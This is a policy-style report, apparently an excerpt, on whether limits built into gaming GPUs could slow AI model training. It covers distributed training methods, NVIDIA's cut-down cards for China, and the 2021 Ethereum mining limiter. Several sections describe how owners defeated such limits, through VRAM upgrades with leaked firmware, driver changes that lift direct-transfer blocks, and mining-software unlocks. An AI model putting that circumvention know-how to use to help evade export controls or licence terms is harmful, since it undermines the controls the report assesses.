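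Software is also reducing the penalty. On the same four gaming cards, SlideDP was on average 1.48 times as fast as MegaTrain, which came out five months earlier.

Most of these tests were short or only adjusted a finished model, which takes far less computation than training one from scratch. At 3,400 tokens per second, the four RTX 4090s would need about six years to train the 32-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. So arithmetic speed still stops a developer from training a large model on a few gaming cards, even though less VRAM does not.

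MegaTrain's method depends on PCIe. Its 14-billion-parameter model has 28 gigabytes of gradients, and the RTX 3090 spent about 72 seconds on each step. If a maker capped the card's outgoing data at 1 gigabyte per second, sending the gradients would take 28 seconds and could still overlap with the arithmetic. At 10 megabytes per second, sending them would take 2,800 seconds, and training would be nearly 40 times slower.

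None of the three systems relies on a disk for its results. Schultheis and Alistarh expect that moving part of the state to a solid-state drive would make transfers about ten times slower, too slow to finish while the GPU is computing.

### Training at half the arithmetic speed

NVIDIA's RTX 5090 already has less memory than the company's data-centre GPUs and no NVLink, and its tensor cores run at half their potential speed in the mode that training normally uses. In *Puro-2B*, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 2 billion parameters from scratch on these cards.

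Luo and colleagues processed the first 439 billion tokens on 24 cards in 10.4 days, and another 960 billion on 96 cards in 7.2 days. The finished model came close to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a similar-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 15 benchmarks. The run took 22,514 card-hours, which they value at about $6,900. That figure covers only the cards and their electricity during the final run, not failed attempts, data preparation or salaries.

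Without the limit on the tensor cores, the same run would still have needed at least half as many card-hours, so the limit cost these developers at most about $3,450. Luo and colleagues calculate that even at half speed, the RTX 5090 still does about 2.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as an H200. They put the cost at $0.31 an hour for the RTX 5090 and $4.00 for the H200.

Developers can also recover some speed by using less precise numbers. In tests at 1.7 billion parameters, switching most of the arithmetic from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers made training 1.36 times as fast, with a very small loss of quality. *Quartet II* (2026) used 4-bit numbers to train a 1.1-billion-parameter model on one RTX 5090 at 1.85 times the 16-bit speed. Developers can get these gains only once, and data-centre GPUs benefit from them too, but they show that limiting a card's speed at one precision does not by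 itself determine how fast it can train.

The lack of NVLink reduced throughput. Each card sustained 238 trillion operations per second in the group of 24 and 192 trillion in the group of 96, because the larger group spent more of each step exchanging gradients. NVIDIA's driver also restricts direct transfers between consumer cards. Luo and colleagues trained without that restriction, but write that their method also works with it, at lower bandwidth. Their servers were connected by a 400-gigabit network of the kind data centres use. The experiment is good evidence that consumer cards can train a small model cheaply, but it provides little evidence about cards with slow links or a model that needs hundreds of times as much computation.

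### How low-communication training works

DiLoCo, the low-communication method mentioned earlier, divides the cards into groups that have fast links inside but only slow ones to each other. Each group needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model. A round of training then goes as follows:

1. All groups start from the same parameters and take different portions of the training text.
2. Each group trains its own copy for a fixed number of ordinary steps, often between 30 and 500, without contacting the others.
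3. For every parameter, each group subtracts the new value from the value at the start of the round.
4. The groups exchange these differences and average them.
5. Every group goes back to the parameters from the start of the round, applies an update based on the average, and begins the next round.

For example, suppose a parameter starts at 0.50 and two groups change it to 0.44 and 0.48. The differences are 0.06 and 0.02, which average 0.04. Subtracting 0.04 from 0.50 gives 0.46, the average of the two new values. DiLoCo also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so a parameter that keeps moving in one direction moves faster. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, reports that DiLoCo's inventors found this greatly improved the model compared with simple averaging.

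Exchanges are rare, but each is as large as in ordinary training, and the links have to carry it all at once while the cards wait. To avoid this, the groups in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) exchange a few layers at a time, keep training while the data is on its way, and send each difference as a 4-bit number.

Douillard and colleagues trained models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters on two groups of cards, and the results were about as good as with ordinary training. They then simulated how much bandwidth larger models would need. To keep the cards busy 95% of the time, ordinary training needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second between the groups, depending on the size of the model. The new method needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second, even for a model with 100 billion parameters. Five gigabits per second is about 0.6 gigabytes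 per second, so the limit of 1 gigabyte per second in the 2023 BIS example would barely slow this kind of training.

However, the method needs more memory, because each group stores two extra numbers per parameter for the update between rounds. This adds 66% to the memory used by the parameters and running averages. The groups can keep most of the extra data in host memory. Douillard and colleagues calculate that a 100-billion-parameter model would then need only about 2% more GPU memory.

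The three changes also depend on each other. In tests for *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), training that continued during the exchange, but without splitting the model into layers, became unstable and failed within about 900 steps, or after about 500 with more frequent exchanges. A developer needs some skill to get around a link limit, although published methods reduce how much.

In the Google team's newer version, a central computer combines the updates of whichever groups are ready, so a slow or broken group no longer holds up the rest. The team simulated 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. With 16 independent groups, 86% of the chips' time went into useful work, compared with 40% for a single group that could drop its failed chips and carry on. Model quality was again comparable to ordinary training. The method would help a developer with a mixed collection of gaming cards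 in different places, though the team worked with data-centre chips.

### Training over the internet

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest internet training run with detailed results. The run trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. At least 70 participants contributed, and they could join and leave as they liked. Each round had about 17 contributors on average and 20 at most. Every participant needed at least eight B200 data-centre GPUs.

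Each round had 30 ordinary steps. Each participant then sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 differences, rounded to 2 bits each, and kept the rest to add to the next round. Including the position of each value, this comes to about 2 gigabytes per participant per round. Each participant also downloaded the others' updates, which would total about 37 gigabytes with 20 participants. In ordinary training that passes the pieces around a ring, each participant would send and receive about 290 gigabytes at every step. Over a 30-step round, Covenant's participants sent about 4,400 times less data than this and received about 230 times less. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a developer could reduce the data 100-fold, and Scher and Thiergart used an estimate of 10,000-fold to set their limit.

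Lidin and colleagues report 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication per round, on connections that carried at most 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. But at those speeds the download would take about ten minutes and the upload more than two. Perhaps each GPU had its own connection of that speed, or part of the transfer happened during the computing. If neither is true, the GPUs would have been busy about two thirds of the time instead of 94.5%. Even that would be a modest penalty for replacing a data-centre network with internet connections.

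At 10 megabits per second, the loosest of the proposed limits of 1 to 10 megabits, the upload takes 26 minutes and the download more than eight hours, so a round would last about 26 times as long as its computing. If the limit applied only to outgoing data, the round would last just 2.3 times as long as its computing. A cap on outgoing data is the only kind that seems compatible with games, so a cap on gaming cards would have to be considerably stricter than one that works in both directions to slow training as much.

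Lidin and colleagues tested six models on seven benchmarks. For the five largest, the table gives the average score and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Where trained | Average of seven | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 57.7% | 32.7% |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 49.0% | 24.2% |
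| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 69.6% | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 69.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One cluster | 71.3% | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2, which used slightly more computation, and a little worse than Llama 2, which was trained on almost twice as much text. It did far better than the two earlier models trained over the internet. However, the five models differ in their training text, which can matter more than link speed. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) reports 61.1% on MMLU for the same run after about 1 trillion tokens. Much of the later rise to 67.1% probably came from a short final phase of training on better text. To measure the loss from slow links alone, someone would have to train a second 72-billion-parameter model on the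 same text in one cluster.

Benchmarks run before fine-tuning may also miss some of the loss. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) points out that most research on DiLoCo measures how well a model predicts text, and that few studies test how the model performs after fine-tuning. Covenant's chatbot version followed instructions correctly 64.7% of the time, compared with 45.5% for K2's chatbot version, but it solved 63.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 79.0% for K2's.

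*DiLoCoX* (2025) describes training a model larger than Covenant-72B, with 107 billion parameters, over a network of 1 gigabit per second. 0G Labs (2026), the company behind it, announced in March 2026 that it had begun training the model again in public, and promised to release the weights and benchmark results at the end. Until those are released, Covenant-72B is better evidence on quality.

Training in a single cluster still reaches a much larger scale. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an open project that began training on 18 trillion tokens in September 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only 23 billion for each token, so the run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly five times as many as Covenant-72B took, and companies' largest runs are even larger.

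Few training runs over the internet have used consumer cards. INTELLECT-1 used up to 112 H100s and Covenant-72B used B200s, both of which are data-center GPUs. The exception is a project called Pluralis. Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) reports that Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of mixed GPUs, including consumer gaming devices. This is an opinion article, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that the run took place.

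### The missing test

The experiments support the earlier calculations for memory and arithmetic. Less VRAM makes training slower and more awkward, but developers can work around this well as long as PCIe is fast. Slower tensor cores raise the cost of training at most roughly in proportion to the slowdown. The evidence on links is harder to apply to gaming cards, because the developers who trained over slow links mostly had data-centre GPUs, and those who used gaming cards mostly had fast networks or a single computer.

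A rough calculation suggests that the combination matters because slower cards are less sensitive to slow links. In one round, a Covenant participant with eight B200s did about 5 × 10¹⁸ operations in 20 minutes. The four RTX 4090s in the SlideDP tests would need almost six hours for the same work. They could send their 2 gigabytes in that time at less than 1 megabit per second, so even the strictest limit that Scher and Thiergart considered for a pod would hardly slow the upload.

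But matching the pace of the original run would take about 300 such computers, each with more than a terabyte of host memory. Covenant never combined more than 20 updates in a round. With 300, each computer would have to download nearly 600 gigabytes per round unless a central server averaged the updates first. Averaging might also work less well with so many copies of the model.

None of these studies tested a PCIe cap on gaming cards. A useful test would train the same language model several times on one model of gaming card, first without limits and then with less VRAM, slower tensor cores and a PCIe cap, separately and together. The people training the model would need time and a reason to work around each limit, because the first attempt at training under a new constraint is rarely the best. The test would also run a range of current games on the same cards, with and without the limits.

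## Cut-down cards on the market: what was removed and what buyers put back

Cards already on sale can't replace such a test, but they show how long a limit lasts once buyers have a reason to remove it. NVIDIA has sold deliberately limited gaming cards for years. It made some of them to satisfy export rules, but it also has a commercial motive. IAPS points out that a company selling both consumer GPUs and more expensive ones for businesses gains if the consumer cards are less useful for large AI workloads, because businesses then have to buy the more expensive ones.

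### Three cards for China

The RTX 4090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card of 2022, has a TPP of about 5,285, so selling it in China has required a licence or an exception since the US tightened its rules in October 2023. At the end of 2023, NVIDIA released the RTX 4090 D as a replacement for China. According to the hardware site TechPowerUp, it has 456 tensor cores instead of 512 and 14,592 ordinary arithmetic units instead of 16,384, a cut of 10.9% in both. The clock speeds are the same, and the memory appears to be too. The cut lowers the TPP to about 4,700, just below the 4,800 threshold.

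The RTX 4090 and RTX 4090 D use the same die, which contains 144 groups of cores. NVIDIA enables 128 of them on the 4090 and 114 on the 4090 D. Chip makers routinely disable part of a large die, usually with fuses, because few dies of that size are free of defects. Buyers seem to have found no way to turn the disabled cores back on. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia gaming GPUs modded with 2X VRAM for AI workloads* describes cards that a Chinese cloud company rented out with twice the factory memory but still listed as RTX 4090 Ds.

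Owners could recover some speed by running the remaining cores faster. Running the RTX 4090 D 2% above its advertised clock speed takes it past 4,800 TPP, and running it 12% above matches a standard RTX 4090. TechPowerUp had heard that NVIDIA would restrict overclocking, but Tom's Hardware later reported in *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* that owners could raise the power limit to 600 watts and regain the lost performance. Owners of the full RTX 4090 can overclock too, so the difference between the two cards remains. The extra heat and electricity matter more to someone running thousands of cards for months than to a gamer.

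The next generation's card, the RTX 5090 D of January 2025, has the same cores, clock speeds and memory as the RTX 5090, but TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025) gives its AI speed as 2,375 trillion operations per second instead of 3,352 trillion. These advertised figures are for 4-bit operations and assume that the chip can skip half of them because they involve zeros. The export formula does not count the speed gained by skipping, so the card's TPP is 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750, again just under the threshold.

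Tom's Hardware called the method behind this cut a mystery. A user of the Chinese forum Chiphell reported that the card locked itself three seconds after detecting certain AI work or cryptocurrency mining, and that it could not work with a second card. The same user apparently found that generative AI ran normally. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, and one forum post is weak evidence. If the report is right, the card had to recognise forbidden work, as NVIDIA's 2021 mining limiter did. For that reason, HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* doubted that the lock would last.

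The RTX 5090 D was not on sale for long. In April 2025, TrendForce's *Intel Reportedly Faces New U.S. AI Chip Crackdown on China* relayed news reports that AI chips now needed a licence for China if their memory bandwidth reached 1,400 gigabytes per second, or if the combined bandwidth of memory and other connections reached 1,700. The card's memory bandwidth is 1,792 gigabytes per second. TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D under a 'full sales ban' in China* then reported that new US restrictions had stopped its sale.

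NVIDIA's third card, the RTX 5090 D V2, followed in August 2025. It has 24 gigabytes of VRAM instead of 32 and a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second. PCIe adds about 128 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, for a total of 1,472. Both the memory bandwidth and the total are below the reported thresholds, which probably explains the size of the cut.

| Card | Tensor cores | VRAM | Memory bandwidth | TPP |
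|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 512 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 5,285 |
| RTX 4090 D | 456 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | about 4,700 |
| RTX 5090 | 680 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 6,704 |
| RTX 5090 D | 680 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 4,750 |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 680 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s | 4,750 |

Воробьев (2026), in *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2*, found the V2 about 5% slower than the RTX 5090 in games, and only at high resolutions. He concluded that its limits matter mainly to people running recent AI models. A memory cut can therefore have little effect on games if enough memory remains, because few games fill 24 gigabytes. A cut to 8 gigabytes would affect games much more.

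But the memory cut probably does little to slow training either. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would need at least 47 of these cards to hold its training state, instead of 35, but a serious training run uses thousands. The lower bandwidth also has little effect on training. A card with the V2's bandwidth needs matrices of about 530 rows, instead of 400, to match the per-card speed Luo and colleagues reached in their smaller group, but language models use matrices with thousands of rows. The weight update would slow down, but it is a small part of each step. Text generation would slow down more, by up to 25%.

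It is unclear how freely NVIDIA can still sell the V2. In May, *La Chine refuse la RTX 5090D V2* (Lautier, 2026) reported that Chinese customs had stopped issuing import permits, and suggested that the government wanted AI companies to use Chinese chips. In June, *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported a denial from Colorful, a Chinese company that makes the cards.

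Some buyers smuggle in the full cards instead of using the cut-down versions. Hardwareluxx's *Micro Center lässt RTX-5090-Käufer eine Erklärung unterschreiben* reports that US prosecutors charged a man in October 2026 with sending about $300 million of NVIDIA hardware, including RTX 4090s and RTX 5090s, to China through Malaysia and Singapore. The US retailer Micro Center now asks RTX 5090 buyers to sign a promise not to export the card.

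### Why workshops can add memory but not memory channels

The die communicates with its VRAM through memory channels, each with its own control circuits on the die and, on these cards, 32 data wires to the board. An RTX 5090 has 16 channels, which gives the 512-bit memory interface on NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* specification page. A datasheet for one V2 card, MSI's *GeForce RTX 5090 D v2 24G VENTUS 3X OC* (2025), lists 384 bits, or 12 channels. Two short formulas give the capacity and the bandwidth:

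capacity = channels × memory chips per channel × size of each chip

bandwidth = channels × 32 wires × speed of each wire ÷ 8 bits per byte

Each memory wire carries 28 gigabits per second on both cards, so the RTX 5090 has a memory bandwidth of 16 × 32 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,792 gigabytes per second and the V2 has 12 × 32 × 28 ÷ 8 = 1,344.

A workshop can change two of the numbers in the first formula, by replacing the memory chips with higher-capacity ones or by fitting two chips per channel, one on each side of the board. Two chips on the same channel share its wires, so the second chip doubles the capacity but leaves the bandwidth the same. Circuits in the die determine the number of channels, so soldering cannot add more. Faster memory would raise the bandwidth, but on the V2 it would have to be a third faster to match the RTX 5090, and the circuits in the die would have to support that speed.

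| Card | Channels | Memory as sold | Memory after the upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 2080 Ti | 11 | 11 chips of 1 GB (11 GB) | 11 chips of 2 GB (22 GB) |
| RTX 3080 | 10 | 10 chips of 1 GB (10 GB) | 10 chips of 2 GB (20 GB) |
| RTX 4080 | 8 | 8 chips of 2 GB (16 GB) | 16 chips of 2 GB (32 GB) |
| RTX 4090 | 12 | 12 chips of 2 GB (24 GB) | 24 chips of 2 GB (48 GB) |

Sellers have offered the 22-gigabyte RTX 2080 Ti on eBay. TechPowerUp quotes one who advertised it at half the price of an RTX 3090, which has almost the same amount of memory. Online sellers have also offered the 20-gigabyte RTX 3080.

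The RTX 4090 takes more work because its board has room for memory on only one side. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes how Chinese factories move the die to a new board with room on both sides. The board costs $142 and twelve extra memory chips cost $288. Including the original $1,599 card, the parts for a 48-gigabyte version total $2,029. Finished cards sold for about $3,320 in China. NVIDIA's RTX 6000 Ada, which has 48 gigabytes and the same die but more active cores, cost $6,800.

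This account and HotHardware's *Wild GeForce RTX 4090 Mod Upgrades VRAM To 48GB* both rely on a video by one Russian technician, but the rented cards in China are separate evidence that such upgrades exist.

The upgraded card also needs firmware that works with the larger memory. Tom's Hardware reports that the technician used a leaked, modified firmware image, so whatever checks the card makes on its firmware did not prevent the upgrade. The die already supported 48 gigabytes, so NVIDIA could reserve that capacity for its professional customers only while nobody else had both a suitable board and suitable firmware.

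The trade in upgraded cards has continued despite rising prices. AI companies' demand for memory has made all large graphics cards more expensive, and Hardwareluxx put the cheapest new RTX 5090 in Germany at almost €6,000 in October 2026, up from about €2,100 at launch. Yet TweakTown reported in August 2026 that 32-gigabyte RTX 4080s had appeared on China's second-hand market, and said they looked less like one-off repair jobs than earlier upgrades. It expected them to be useful mainly for running trained models.

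A 96-gigabyte RTX 5090 may be next. In September 2026, Gerke reported one in *RTX 5090 mit 96 GB in China aufgetaucht* but questioned its price and specifications. That much memory is at least possible, because NVIDIA's RTX PRO 6000 uses the same die and has 96 gigabytes.

The V2 would be harder to restore fully. It uses the same die as the RTX 5090, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* infers that NVIDIA has disabled four of the 16 memory channels and left four memory-chip positions on the board empty. A workshop could fill those positions, but the added chips wouldn't work unless the channels were re-enabled. Whether anyone could do that depends on whether NVIDIA disabled them with a fuse or firmware.

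Either is plausible. Enthusiasts working with RTX 20 cards discovered that firmware can switch off individual memory channels. Repair shops have since used this to save cards with one faulty channel, which is why some RTX 3090s have 20 gigabytes instead of 24. Even without the four channels, a workshop could in principle fit two chips to each of the other 12 and reach 48 gigabytes. The V2's bandwidth is therefore a more durable limit than its capacity.

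### NVLink and direct transfers between cards

NVIDIA has restricted communication between gaming cards by removing the NVLink circuits from the die and using its driver to block direct data transfers over PCIe.

The RTX 3090 of 2020 still had an NVLink connector, but it could join only two cards. In larger groups, data had to travel over PCIe, which slowed training considerably. *CGX* (2021) compared a computer with eight RTX 3090s, which exchanged data at 15 gigabytes per second, with NVIDIA's DGX-1, a data-centre server with eight GPUs and NVLink. With the same software, the DGX-1 trained models more than twice as fast.

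The RTX 40 generation has no NVLink. TechPowerUp's *Jensen Confirms* (2022) reports that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told journalists the company needed the space for something else. Windows Central's *Nvidia kills off NVLink on RTX 4090* quotes him as saying that NVIDIA used the space for more AI processing. By NVIDIA's account, then, the cut that most separates gaming cards from data-centre GPUs was not meant to make the gaming cards worse at AI.

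According to NVIDIA, the RTX 4090's die does not support NVLink, so a workshop can't restore the link by adding a connector. The professional RTX 6000 Ada, which uses the same die and costs more than four times as much, has no NVLink either, and NVIDIA would have had a good reason to enable the circuits on that card if they were present. Tom's Hardware's *Gigabyte's RTX 4090 has Traces of NVLink* reports that an overclocker took apart a Gigabyte card and found a place for NVLink contacts on the board, though without any copper, which briefly made it look as if only the connector was missing.

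Huang told journalists in 2022 that the new cards could exchange data directly over PCIe instead. In a peer-to-peer transfer, one card writes straight into another card's VRAM. Otherwise, the first card must copy the data to the computer's main memory and the second must fetch it from there. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia confirms GeForce cards lack P2P support*, GTX 10 cards could make peer-to-peer transfers over PCIe, RTX 20 cards could make them only over NVLink, and RTX 30 cards failed when the computer maker Puget Systems tested them for it.

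The RTX 4090 at first appeared to support peer-to-peer transfers between cards. In one test by Puget Systems, turning the feature on made transfers faster, but in another the data failed verification. Months later, an NVIDIA employee wrote on the company's forum that the RTX 4090 does not support peer-to-peer transfers and that future drivers would stop reporting that it does. NVIDIA's *P2P issue using two RTX 5090 GPUs* gave the same answer about the next generation and referred the customer to professional and data-centre cards.

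The evidence suggests that "not supported" means the software refuses to use the circuits, not that they are missing. Puget Systems found that transfers worked on the RTX 6000 Ada, which has the same die as the RTX 4090. Luo and colleagues concluded that the driver, not the hardware, also enforces the block on the RTX 5090. They found the same for a second block, which stops network cards from reading the GPU's memory directly, and trained with neither block in place. NVIDIA had relied on owners not altering its driver.

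The block on direct transfers between cards slows training less than the loss of NVLink does, because it sends data by a longer route but doesn't cap its speed. Schultheis and Alistarh tested four RTX 4090s that sent all their traffic through main memory, and the cards still came almost as close to their maximum speed as a single card did with a smaller model.

Tom's Hardware describes these restrictions as a way for NVIDIA to protect its professional cards. It also reports that some companies built cheap servers from RTX 3090s with blower coolers, which push hot air out of the back of the case and so suit machines with many cards. Those versions of the RTX 3090 soon disappeared from shops. The Chinese kits for the 48-gigabyte RTX 4090 include a blower cooler, so buyers have put that feature back too.

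### The ban on data centres in the driver licence

NVIDIA added its best-known restriction in December 2017 by changing the licence for its GeForce driver, not the cards. The new licence banned use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. Digital Trends' *Nvidia’s updates EULA to ban the use of gamer-oriented GPUs* compares the price of a fast gaming card at the time, about $700, with $9,000 for a data-centre GPU. NVIDIA argued that it had never designed gaming cards to run around the clock in crowded racks. One researcher complained that the company could have withdrawn the warranty instead of exposing scientists to legal threats.

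The NVIDIA licence with the blockchain exception covers only the software and explicitly excludes the sale of hardware. This makes little difference in practice, because a card is of little use for AI without NVIDIA's driver. The NVIDIA licence of February 2025 has no blockchain exception. It forbids users from bypassing technical limits in the software, which seems to cover the block on direct transfers. Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses the licence and must destroy all copies of the driver. NVIDIA can ask users for information to check compliance.

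Neither version defines a data centre. In response to the original change, TechRadar asked in *Here’s where Nvidia doesn’t want you to run its GeForce GPUs* whether a university's computing cluster would count and how NVIDIA would enforce the rule. Neither question has a clear public answer.

No lawsuit over the clause seems to have become public. NVIDIA may still enforce it privately, because its licence sends most disputes to private arbitration and warning letters normally stay private too. But any such enforcement has not stopped the practice. The Chinese cloud company mentioned earlier openly advertised its modified gaming cards, even though both versions of the licence also prohibit commercial hosting. At most, the clause probably deters large companies that have lawyers and want to keep buying from NVIDIA. A developer in China who already relies on smuggled or modified cards has much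 less to lose.

### Where the limits stand

Each date in the table is that of the first card or licence with the limit, except for direct transfers, where it is the date NVIDIA confirmed the limit for the RTX 4090.

| Limit | Layer | Date | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use in data centres | Driver licence | 2017 | In force, but no known court case and open breaches |
| VRAM of 10 to 24 GB on the RTX 2080 Ti, 3080, 4080 and 4090 | Board and firmware | 2018 | Undone: workshops sell cards with twice the memory |
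| No NVLink on the RTX 40 and 50 generations | Circuit missing from the die | 2022 | Holds |
| No direct transfers between cards over PCIe | Driver | 2023 | Undone: Luo and colleagues trained without the block |
| 10.9% fewer cores on the RTX 4090 D | Die, probably fuses | 2023 | Appears to hold, though overclocking recovers some speed |
| 29% lower AI speed on the RTX 5090 D | Unclear, reportedly driver or firmware | January 2025 | Sales reportedly stopped in 2025 |
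| 12 memory channels instead of 16 on the RTX 5090 D V2 | Die, by fuse or firmware | August 2025 | No known restoration; reports conflict on imports to China |

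## The mining limiter of 2021 and why a check in the video BIOS is weak

Most of these limits slow a card down whatever it is used for. In February 2021, however, NVIDIA halved the speed at which a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and left every other use alone. A lock against training AI models would also have to slow one use without affecting the others.

Until September 2022, the Ethereum network paid people for mining, a race in which each miner's computer put different numbers through the same calculation, called a hash, until one of them found a result that the network accepted. A miner's income depended on the hash rate, the number of attempts per second, measured in millions (MH/s). GPUs were good at this calculation, and when Ethereum's price rose sharply, miners bought large numbers of gaming cards, which were already scarce.

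### How the limiter came undone

NVIDIA announced the limit on 18 February 2021, a week before the card went on sale for $329. Writing for the company in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) explained that the driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. NVIDIA also launched CMP, a separate line of mining cards that could not display graphics.

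NVIDIA first said that nobody could hack the software to remove the limit. A later version of the statement, in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the silicon and the BIOS protected it. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, NVIDIA also ruled out going back to an older driver as a way around the limit.

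NVIDIA itself broke the limit less than three weeks after the card went on sale. In March it gave software developers and Windows testers a driver that lacked part of the limiter. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) reports tests by Hardwareluxx in which the hash rate rose from 21.7 to over 41 MH/s. NVIDIA admitted that the driver contained "code used for internal development which removes the hash rate limiter" and withdrew it. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* notes that other websites were already offering copies by then.

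The driver left part of the limiter in place. In a computer with several cards, only the main one ran at full speed. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, notes that the driver still checked the width of the PCIe link, since mining computers often connect many cards over narrow links. The driver was also for Windows, while large mining operations preferred Linux.

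NVIDIA then revised the limiter. RTX 3060s that shipped from mid-May 2021 needed a newer driver, and later that month the company added the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". TechPowerUp reports that a revised RTX 3060 ran at about 21 MH/s from the start, while the original started at 40 and slowed down after a while. The revised card was just as fast in games. Wuebbling wrote in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* that cards people had already bought would keep their full speed.

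The revised limiter worked fully for about three months. In August 2021, a new version of a popular mining program recovered up to 70% of full speed on the limited cards, even with NVIDIA's latest drivers, according to Liu's *NBMiner Partially Cracks Nvidia Anti-Mining Limiter*. On 7 May 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced that it could restore full speed on most models, according to The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022). Twelve days later, NiceHash could also restore 90% of full speed on the two models that had a third version of the limiter, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

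Ethereum stopped using miners on 15 September 2022, in a change called the Merge. A month later NVIDIA released a driver without the limiter and did not mention the removal in its release notes.

| Date | Card | Limited (MH/s) | Afterwards (MH/s) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | RTX 3060 | 21.7 | over 41 | NVIDIA's developer driver |
| August 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | 30 | 40.5 | Mining software |
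| May 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | 77 | 108 to 110 | Mining software |
| October 2022 | RTX 3080 Ti | 75 | over 103 | NVIDIA's ordinary driver |

The August figure is the least reliable, because Tom's Hardware's *RTX 3060 Ti LHR Receives a 35% Hashrate Boost in NBMiner* (2021) took it from a Twitter user. Tom's Hardware measured the May figures itself for *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry*. The October figures come from PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), which tested an offshoot of Ethereum that the limiter had also slowed.

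The public knows why the limit failed in March 2021 but not why it failed in May 2022. Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* reports that NiceHash kept its method secret, presumably so that NVIDIA could not respond.

### Whether the BIOS ever mattered

After the March failure, reports disagreed about the handshake. TechPowerUp concluded that the limiter had been in the driver all along. The first report, from the Japanese site PC Watch, had described a modified driver together with a modified BIOS. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Cops to Uncapping Crypto Performance on RTX 3060* mentions that some miners seemed to need a modified BIOS, although the site's own test did not need one.

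Mui's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed* quotes two German sites, Hardwareluxx and ComputerBase, as finding that the driver alone was enough to bypass the limiter. Hardwareluxx's card even mined faster with its original BIOS, at 41 MH/s, than with the changed one, at 35 MH/s.

That does not prove that NVIDIA's claim of a handshake was false. Smith describes a system in which the card checks signatures on both the BIOS and the driver. A signature shows who issued the software, not what it does. The developer driver was a genuine NVIDIA product, so the card accepted it, and the handshake could have worked exactly as designed without protecting the limiter.

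The BIOS had a clearer role on the revised cards, where it required a minimum driver version, according to *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* (Smith, 2021). In *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021), Smith had already guessed that a fuse in the GPU sets the oldest BIOS the GPU will accept, the BIOS sets the oldest driver, and the driver slows mining. NVIDIA gave too few details to confirm this.

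The October 2022 driver supports his account. It raised the hash rate of an RTX 3080 Ti, a model NVIDIA had sold only with the limit, and PC Gamer reports no change to the card's BIOS. So an NVIDIA driver could lift the limit even on revised cards. Probably the BIOS controlled which drivers the card would work with, and the drivers detected mining.

### What a check in the video BIOS would have to assume

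Suppose a maker goes further and puts a check against AI training in the video BIOS. The BIOS does most of its work at power-on, before there is any training to detect. It could set a fixed limit then, but this would also slow games. To stop only training, it has to load a routine into one of the small controllers on the die that monitors the card's work for as long as the computer is on. Such a lock depends on seven assumptions.

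One weakness is that the video BIOS image containing the check remains on a rewritable memory chip. An owner can still overwrite a signed image, although signing stops the GPU die from running the replacement.

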